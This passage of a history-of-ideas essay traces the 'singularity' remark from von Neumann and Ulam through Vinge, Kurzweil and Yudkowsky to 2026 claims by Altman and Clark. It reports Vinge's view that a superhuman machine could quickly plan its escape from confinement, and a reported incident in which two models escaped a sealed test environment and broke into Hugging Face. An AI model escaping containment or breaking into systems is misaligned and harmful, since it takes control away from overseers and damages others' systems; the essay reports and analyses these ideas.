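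In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge distinguished a *hard takeoff*, which is over very quickly, from a *soft takeoff*, which takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end. People could revise their models during a soft takeoff. Superhuman minds might still transform the world, but the word "singularity" would fit much less well.

### "Normal progress"

In his 1993 paper, Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence in full and comments that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", though he appears to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". This was the first major reinterpretation of the remark, and Vinge made it openly. Eight years later, in the interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he repeated that von Neumann's notion "was not quite the same thing".

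Vinge makes a small mistake in this comment when he credits von Neumann with using the term, because he has introduced the quotation as Ulam's paraphrase, and a paraphrase can't establish von Neumann's own wording. The word "still" also suggests that von Neumann was partway to Vinge's own idea. Vinge dropped the word from *Technological Singularity*, the revised version he published later in 1993.

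"Normal progress" is the right reading of Ulam's sentence. He mentions technology and ways of living but not minds or machines, and he reports elsewhere that nuclear energy was the technology von Neumann expected to transform society. The essay supports this reading, since the machines in it carry out people's plans.

Vinge and von Neumann disagreed about what normal progress would do. Vinge thought that without superhuman intelligence there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted a golden age in which progress comes to an end. Von Neumann expected ordinary technology to cause a crisis because it had outgrown the earth and the states on it. He thought this was enough to make the present way of life impossible, even without a superhuman mind. Vinge therefore replaced von Neumann's cause with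 superhuman intelligence and also denied that fast progress alone would be enough.

### Von Neumann's machines that make machines

Vinge's interpretation of von Neumann's views is less certain than his interpretation of the sentence about an approaching singularity, because von Neumann did think about machines that produce better machines. He discussed them at a symposium in California in 1948 and in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949.

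Von Neumann started from the puzzle of how living things reproduce without getting simpler, and how some of their descendants have become far more complex over long periods. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as the tools to build it, so it seems that the builder must always be more complicated than its product. Machines should therefore get simpler over several generations.

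Von Neumann's solution has three main parts. Machine A builds whatever a coded description tells it to build. Machine B copies descriptions. Machine C controls the other two. It has A build the new machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine. If the description covers A, B and C together, the whole system reproduces itself, including the description. If the plan of another machine is added to the description, the system builds that too. A chance error in the description works like a mutation because later generations inherit it.

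Von Neumann concluded that machines below a "critical size" can produce only simpler machines, but that above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine able to produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". These words are from his Illinois lectures, which Arthur Burks edited for publication in 1966. Good's 1959 report is remarkably similar, down to the "critical size", but Good wrote it before the lectures were published, and Turing had already used the comparison in print.

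The crucial difference between von Neumann's machine and Good's is where the better design comes from. Von Neumann's machine can build something better than itself if it has a better description, which must come from an outside designer or lucky accidents. Good's machine works out the better description itself. Von Neumann explained how complexity can increase without intelligence, as it does in evolution. That increase is slow if it depends on chance, and it doesn't imply that a machine will ever outthink its makers.

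One story also suggests that von Neumann saw no limit to what machines might do. The physicist Edwin Jaynes attended a talk at Princeton in 1948 at which somebody objected that a mere machine can't really think. Jaynes recalled that von Neumann asked the questioner to say precisely what a machine could not do, and offered to build a machine that could do it. The offer covers only tasks that can be stated precisely, and it concerns what machines could do in principle.

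*The Computer and the Brain*, which von Neumann prepared for lectures at Yale and left unfinished at his death, is even more cautious. It compares nerve cells with electronic parts in speed, size, energy use and accuracy. Electronic parts were far faster, but nerve cells were much smaller, used very little energy and worked in parallel. He estimated that a brain might need to store 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits in a lifetime, assuming that ten billion nerve cells each received 14 impressions a second for about sixty years and that nothing was ever truly forgotten.

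Good thought that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which a machine of the early 1960s could already store without much difficulty. Even at a thousand bits per statement, his figure is 28 billion times smaller than von Neumann's. Someone who believed von Neumann's figure had little reason to expect a machine to match the brain soon. Von Neumann's book ends by suggesting that the brain's own language is quite unlike mathematics, and it does not forecast machines that surpass people. Because the book is unfinished, the lack of a forecast is only weak evidence that he didn't expect such machines.

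By 1949, von Neumann had most of the pieces of an argument like Good's and could have put them together in conversation. The story that he warned Klari about computers in 1945 suggests that he thought them dangerous. If the undated conversation with Ulam took place around the time of the Illinois lectures, the idea would have been fresh in his mind. But if the remark was about thinking machines, von Neumann must have made the connection, told Ulam, and never used it in the essay, and Ulam must have left it out of the same obituary in which he praised the work on automata. Von Neumann may have had machines in mind as part of the general acceleration, but he probably did not mean the creation of superhuman intelligence.

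### Competition and prevention

Von Neumann's and Vinge's views are most alike on banning technology. Vinge argues that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". Advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Von Neumann had likewise argued in his essay that a ban rewards whoever breaks it.

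Vinge relies almost entirely on competition, whereas von Neumann also relied on the difficulty of separating useful techniques from harmful ones and on the outlook of industrial civilisation. The argument from competition suits automation better than it suits most weapons, because a firm that automates its work gains at once, while a rival who secretly builds germ weapons gains nothing until a war.

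But Vinge also argues that nobody could control a superhuman machine. He rejects the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine such machines and examine their output safely. A mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers could spend ten years planning its escape in about five minutes. Strict built-in rules would not help either, because rules tight enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build the version without them. But if no one can control a superhuman machine, a country gains nothing by building it first. A government that believed Vinge would have a strong reason to stop just short of the threshold, and to want its rivals to stop there too.

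Vinge could answer that no one will know where the threshold is. He expects the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who will protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Every step before the last is profitable, and researchers cannot tell the last step from the others. This answer rescues the argument but makes ignorance, as well as competition, an obstacle to a ban. Better ways of measuring how close a system is to the threshold would then make an agreement more feasible, a possibility Vinge does not allow for when he says flatly that "it will" happen.

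Vinge still saw a reason to act. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small and that people still have the freedom "to establish initial conditions", though he admitted that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Von Neumann advised people to keep making small, correct decisions for as long as the danger lasted, whereas Vinge's small decisions all have to come before the singularity.

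## How Kurzweil and later writers have used the remark

Vinge quoted the remark in full and warned that von Neumann had been thinking of "normal progress". Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose books brought the Singularity to a mass audience, left out the warning and part of the remark when he quoted it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Many people know the remark only in his version.

### What Kurzweil makes of it

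Kurzweil writes that in the 1950s von Neumann "was quoted as saying" the sentence, but he replaces the words "and changes in the mode of human life, which" after "technology" with an ellipsis. This omits half the subject of the conversation. More importantly, dropping "which" turns Ulam's description of a topic of conversation into a statement that Kurzweil attributes to von Neumann.

Kurzweil then finds two observations in the remark, "acceleration and singularity". He explains the first as the idea that progress is exponential, and the second as the idea that exponential growth begins almost unnoticed and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". Ulam's sentence makes neither claim. "Ever accelerating" fits hyperbolic growth as well as exponential growth, and Ulam gives no rate. Kurzweil's second observation also replaces the singularity with a feature of exponential curves, which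 have no singularity.

Kurzweil's definition is closer to the remark than Vinge's. He describes the Singularity as a future period when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid, its impact so deep" that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects superhuman machines to bring this about, but he does not include them in the definition.

In 2012 Kurzweil wrote a foreword to the third edition of von Neumann's *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). This time he names Ulam as the source and restores the phrase about human life. But he writes that Ulam "quoted von Neumann as having said" the sentence, although Ulam put no quotation marks around it. He again omits "which", now without an ellipsis, and changes "gives" to "give".

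In the foreword, Kurzweil also gives the remark new importance by making accelerating progress towards a singularity the fifth of five key ideas behind the information age. He introduces this idea while describing what von Neumann does in the book, so a reader could easily expect to find it there, but the book compares computers with brains and does not discuss the future of history. Kurzweil adds, without citing a supporting passage, that von Neumann was confident that people would eventually have both the hardware and the software of human intelligence, and that he prepared the lectures for this reason.

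### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory, the *law of accelerating returns*, is that evolution and technology both progress exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. In a second feedback, people invest more in improving a technology as it gets cheaper, so the growth rate itself rises. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with more than a trillion dollars in yearly revenue by 2005. Kurzweil argues, as Stine did about vehicles, that progress in any one kind of device eventually levels off but another kind takes over, as integrated circuits did from separate transistors.

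In his law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. He concludes that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, roughly a thousand times that of the twentieth century.

The arithmetic is easy to check. If the rate t years after 2000 is 2^(t/10) times the rate in 2000, the progress made by 2100 is

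∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years,

which is reasonably close to his figure. The same rule gives 14.4 years for the twentieth century, and the ratio is exactly 1,024. But the rule gives that ratio for every century compared with the one before, so it does not show that the twenty-first is special.

Kurzweil accepts that his curve has no singular point. He writes that growth rates will "still be finite", but so extreme that the changes will seem to rupture history, at least to people who have not enhanced their minds. Yet he explains the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, which does have a singular point, at x = 0.

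The "knee", where an exponential curve seems to turn from flat to steep, is also a problem because its position depends on the graph's scale. The vertical axis of Kurzweil's illustration runs to 160. If it ran to 160,000, the bend would appear about ten doublings further to the right. His claim that technology was reaching the knee in 2005 therefore depends on how he drew the graph. A knee is more meaningful if growth is going to level off. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil uses, argues that real growth follows an S-shaped curve and that a quantity at the apparent knee can grow only by another factor of about 100.

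Kurzweil's most striking evidence is a chart, "Countdown to Singularity", that plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened and the other shows how long it took for the next to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly along a straight line.

A straight line with a slope of one on that chart means hyperbolic growth, as in von Foerster's doublings, rather than exponential growth. Every gap is a fixed share of the time between the milestone and the present. If that share is one half, for example, milestones would fall 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before today. This pattern is incompatible with a rate that has always doubled every decade, because over a thousand years such a rate would have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Kurzweil writes that the rate is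 doubling every decade "right now", which allows for slower doubling in the past, but then the long-run pattern is not a simple exponential.

The chart cannot supply a date for the singularity either, because the milestones crowd together at whatever date the author counts back from, which for Kurzweil was about 2005. Counting back from 2045 would hardly change the line, since an event 1,000 years before 2005 is 1,040 years before 2045, and these are almost the same point on a logarithmic scale.

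Critics can also object that people remember recent inventions in more detail than old ones, so a list made in any century would show events crowding towards its own time. Kurzweil answers that the pattern does not depend on his choices, because fifteen different lists show it. This addresses his personal bias, but not a bias that modern compilers share.

### Why 2045

Because the curve has no special point, Kurzweil needs a threshold. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his prediction that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. In 2005 he reached the date by counting calculations per second:

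- He put a human brain at 10¹⁶, so ten billion brains would perform 10²⁶.
- He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s.
- If people spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, they would buy a billion times that, or 10³⁵, which is a billion times the human total.

Kurzweil expected machines to match the computing power of all human brains in the early 2030s, but did not count that as the Singularity because he thought the change would not yet be profound enough. The date therefore depends on his judgement of what is profound. At one doubling a year, a millionfold threshold would move it to about 2035 and a trillionfold one to about 2055. (He expected doublings to get faster, which would make these shifts smaller.)

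In his foreword to von Neumann's book, Kurzweil argues that its estimate of the brain's memory is far too high, because people keep only a small part of their experience and store it as sequences of high-level patterns.

Kurzweil's nearer-term forecasts give some idea of how well the method works. He expected supercomputers to reach the brain's speed by 2010, and in the foreword he wrote that engineers were just building the first ones to do so. He also expected the same power to cost $1,000 by about 2020, a forecast that was early by a wider margin. A leading graphics card of 2022 cost $1,599 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second at ordinary precision, so $1,000 bought roughly a two-hundredth of what he had forecast. The gap would be considerably smaller with the less precise arithmetic that AI systems often use. Even a factor of 200 is less than eight yearly doublings, so the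 forecast was off by a modest number of years. Kurzweil rated his own accuracy in 2010 at 86 percent, though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

The neuroscientist David Linden makes a more serious criticism. He argues that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with understanding biology. Brain scans may improve exponentially while understanding grows only steadily. This matters because Kurzweil expected programmers to get the software of intelligence by working out how the brain produces it. In 2005 he predicted a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades.

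Linden was right about the brain, which neuroscientists still do not understand in that detail. But his objection weakened the forecast less than it seemed to, because AI developers found another route and trained large networks on huge amounts of text. The objection still applies to the threshold of a billion. Kurzweil measures intelligence by counting calculations, and nobody knows whether a billion times as many calculations would make a civilisation a billion times as intelligent, or what "a billion times as intelligent" would mean.

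### How the quotation changed

Kurzweil's two versions are among several. Smith corrects a *Forbes* article by Rob Toews for making von Neumann the speaker. The article's wording is identical to that of Kurzweil's foreword, including the correction of Ulam's "gives" to "give". Toews may not have used the foreword itself, but he evidently did not copy the sentence from the obituary.

| Version | Speaker | Difference from Ulam's sentence |
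|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Von Neumann, paraphrased by Ulam | None |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Von Neumann | Ellipsis in place of "and changes in the mode of human life, which" |
| Kurzweil's foreword, 2012 | Von Neumann, quoted by Ulam | No "which"; "give" for "gives" |
| *Forbes*, in Smith | Von Neumann, "1958" | Same as the foreword |
| Poundstone, 2019 | Ulam | Ellipsis in place of "as we know them" |
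| Singularity Weblog | Von Neumann | Paraphrase with "a looming event horizon" |

Poundstone's cut changes the meaning most. The other versions mostly change who is speaking and how firmly. Ulam recalled a topic of conversation, while *Forbes* presents the remark as a declaration by a famous scientist.

The "event horizon" probably comes from later books and articles about the Singularity, where the image is common. Kurzweil uses it in the first paragraph of his first chapter, three pages before he quotes the remark. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, which opens a computer scientist's sceptical series, describes the Singularity as "a cultural event horizon". A writer who knew the idea from such descriptions could easily have assumed that von Neumann used the image too.

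Kurzweil also shortens Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine. He ends the quotation with a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make", which removes Good's proviso that the machine be docile. Kurzweil discusses the dangers of AI elsewhere in the book, so he was not hiding them, but the cut makes Good seem more optimistic than he was.

### Singularitarians

As the Singularity gained followers, they needed a name. The Extropians were a group who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, and in 1991 one of them, Mark Plus, defined a *singularitarian* as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". This definition included believers who were terrified of the event or did nothing about it.

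The word "singularitarian" then acquired an activist sense. In 2000 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which required singularitarians to regard the Singularity as possible and beneficial, and to work towards it. He also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year, at first to bring about superhuman intelligence sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he started working on how to make one that was. Since then the word has usually implied trying to make the Singularity safe as well as to make it happen.

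Kurzweil defines a singularitarian more loosely, as anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life. Von Neumann might just qualify under this definition, if the singularity he discussed with Ulam was the same thing. He would not qualify in the activist sense, because nothing in the remark suggests that either man wanted to hurry the event along.

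### Yudkowsky's three schools

People had come to use the word "singularity" for so many ideas that Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions | Kurzweil |
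| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | The process runs away very fast, up to physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, Kurzweil predicts that by 2100 the machine part of our intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as the unaided human part. If nobody can predict what happens after superhuman minds appear, he has no basis for this figure. If such minds speed up their own improvement, they should reach it long before 2100. Yet Kurzweil introduces his account of the Singularity with long quotations from Vinge and Good, as if all three men were describing the same event.

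The remark supports one part of one core claim, that change is getting faster. It does not mention a smooth curve or give a reason for the acceleration, whereas the first school holds that technology feeds on itself. The remark also partly fits the second school, since human affairs that could not continue "as we know them" would be different in kind. But Ulam does not attribute the difference to smarter minds, and a person can expect an unfamiliar future without thinking it wholly unpredictable. The remark does not support the idea of an intelligence explosion.

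Yudkowsky also writes that a thesis needs premises that lead to a conclusion. He criticizes definitions that contain no argument, such as an old Extropian one that placed the Singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. The remark fails this standard because Ulam reported a conclusion without whatever premises he and von Neumann discussed. That omission helps to explain why members of all three schools could adopt the remark.

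Yudkowsky says that Vinge "coined the word" and that the event horizon is therefore its original meaning. This is fair if he means the Singularity as the name of a specific event. But Ulam had used the word with a different meaning, for a break in human history, 25 years before Vinge's article in *Omni*.

### Altman's three dates

By 2025 some heads of AI companies were saying the singularity had already begun. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." As evidence, he said that hundreds of millions of people relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT every day and that AI agents had begun to do real intellectual work. He expected systems capable of original insights in 2026.

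Altman added that it all felt "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, though in other important ways the decade would be unlike any before it. This is very different from the remark's idea of an end to human affairs as we know them, since Altman thought the most important parts of life might not change much.

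In July 2026 Altman went further, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way" (Zahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*).

In December 2026, Sam Altman said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he expected the next models, given enough computing power, to invent things that had been impossible, from new chips to space elevators. He also wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself, because he was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people.

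In eighteen months, Altman had placed the event in the past, the present and the near future, in that order. If he meant the same thing each time, he was moving backwards. More probably he uses the word loosely for a long transition whose start nobody can fix. The journalists could not fix its meaning either:

- Quiroz-Gutierrez defines the singularity as AI that surpasses humans.
- Zahn defines it as technology that can improve itself.
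- Stanciuc defines it as AI-driven change that outruns people's ability to follow it.
- Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, adds that AI escapes human control, and notes that nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold.

Altman's December wording fits the remark better than his July wording. Ulam described a process that "gives the appearance of approaching" a singularity, and people who see it approaching have not yet reached it.

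### Clark's speech to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explained more carefully what he meant by the singularity. He gave a lecture to economists, bankers and officials at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, and published the text in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He uses the term for a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He takes this idea from Vinge and says that in 2026 "we have gained convincing evidence that it has now begun".

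Clark cites evidence from several fields. AI systems had produced solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, often supplying the core insight. These included the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and the Jacobian conjecture. Researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and find new drug candidates, and AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Clark stresses that most of this came from the same underlying technology, so progress in one field is a reason to expect it in the others.

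This is far better evidence than a feeling about the pace of change. It shows that AI can do original scientific work, which a sceptic in 2020 could reasonably have doubted. But Clark defines the singularity by the speed of progress as a whole, and his examples are individual achievements. He only predicts that overall progress will accelerate "in the coming years".

Clark supplies a way to test the claim. He says that for half a century the number of researchers has grown rapidly while research productivity has fallen. If AI reverses that decline across many fields, his definition will have strong support. More code is weaker evidence, since a tenfold increase in code need not mean a tenfold increase in discoveries.

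What Clark describes does not yet fit the 1958 sense. He describes accelerating technology and expects the change to be disorienting and possibly dangerous. But he was advising finance officials on how countries could share the benefits of AI, which assumes that finance officials, countries and economic policy will still exist.

### Replies

Much of the argument in July was about an incident OpenAI had disclosed days before Altman's interview. During a test of their hacking skills, two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included the incident. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping was only part of what the singularity would require. The models had not set their own goals or sustained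 themselves. They were working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney gave a more theoretical reply, which Mapping Ignorance republished as *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They take two requirements from Vinge, that a machine be more intelligent than people and that it repeatedly improve itself, and argue that current systems meet neither. A language model's internal settings do not change while people use it, so the models that broke into Hugging Face were the same afterwards as before.

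That is true, but it does not rule out Good's process, in which a machine designs a better successor and does not have to change itself. If a model with fixed settings does much of the research for the next model, there is a loop between generations. The important factor is the share of that research that people still do, and Clark's figures on code suggest that it is falling.

Riemer and Peter's other argument is a problem for their own test. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If so, "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning, and no machine can pass or fail the test. Good's definition avoids this problem by requiring the machine to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, which rules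 out a system that fails at a child's task.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that none of the executives has defined the term. He also argues that people can still switch AI off, and that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again. The first objection is valid against Altman but not against Clark. The evidence about jobs counts against claims that AI has already transformed the economy, but not against Clark's claim about science. Marcus doubts that later generations will pick out any single moment as the singularity.

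The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a middle position. He sees the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but thinks current systems cannot keep learning, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also points out that an astronaut who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special when crossing the event horizon, even though they cannot return.

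If the singularity is like that, Altman could have been right when he said in 2025 that we had passed the event horizon, and the normality of daily life would not be evidence for or against his claim. The singularity in Ulam's sentence is easier to recognise, because people who had passed it would notice that human affairs no longer went on in the way they knew.
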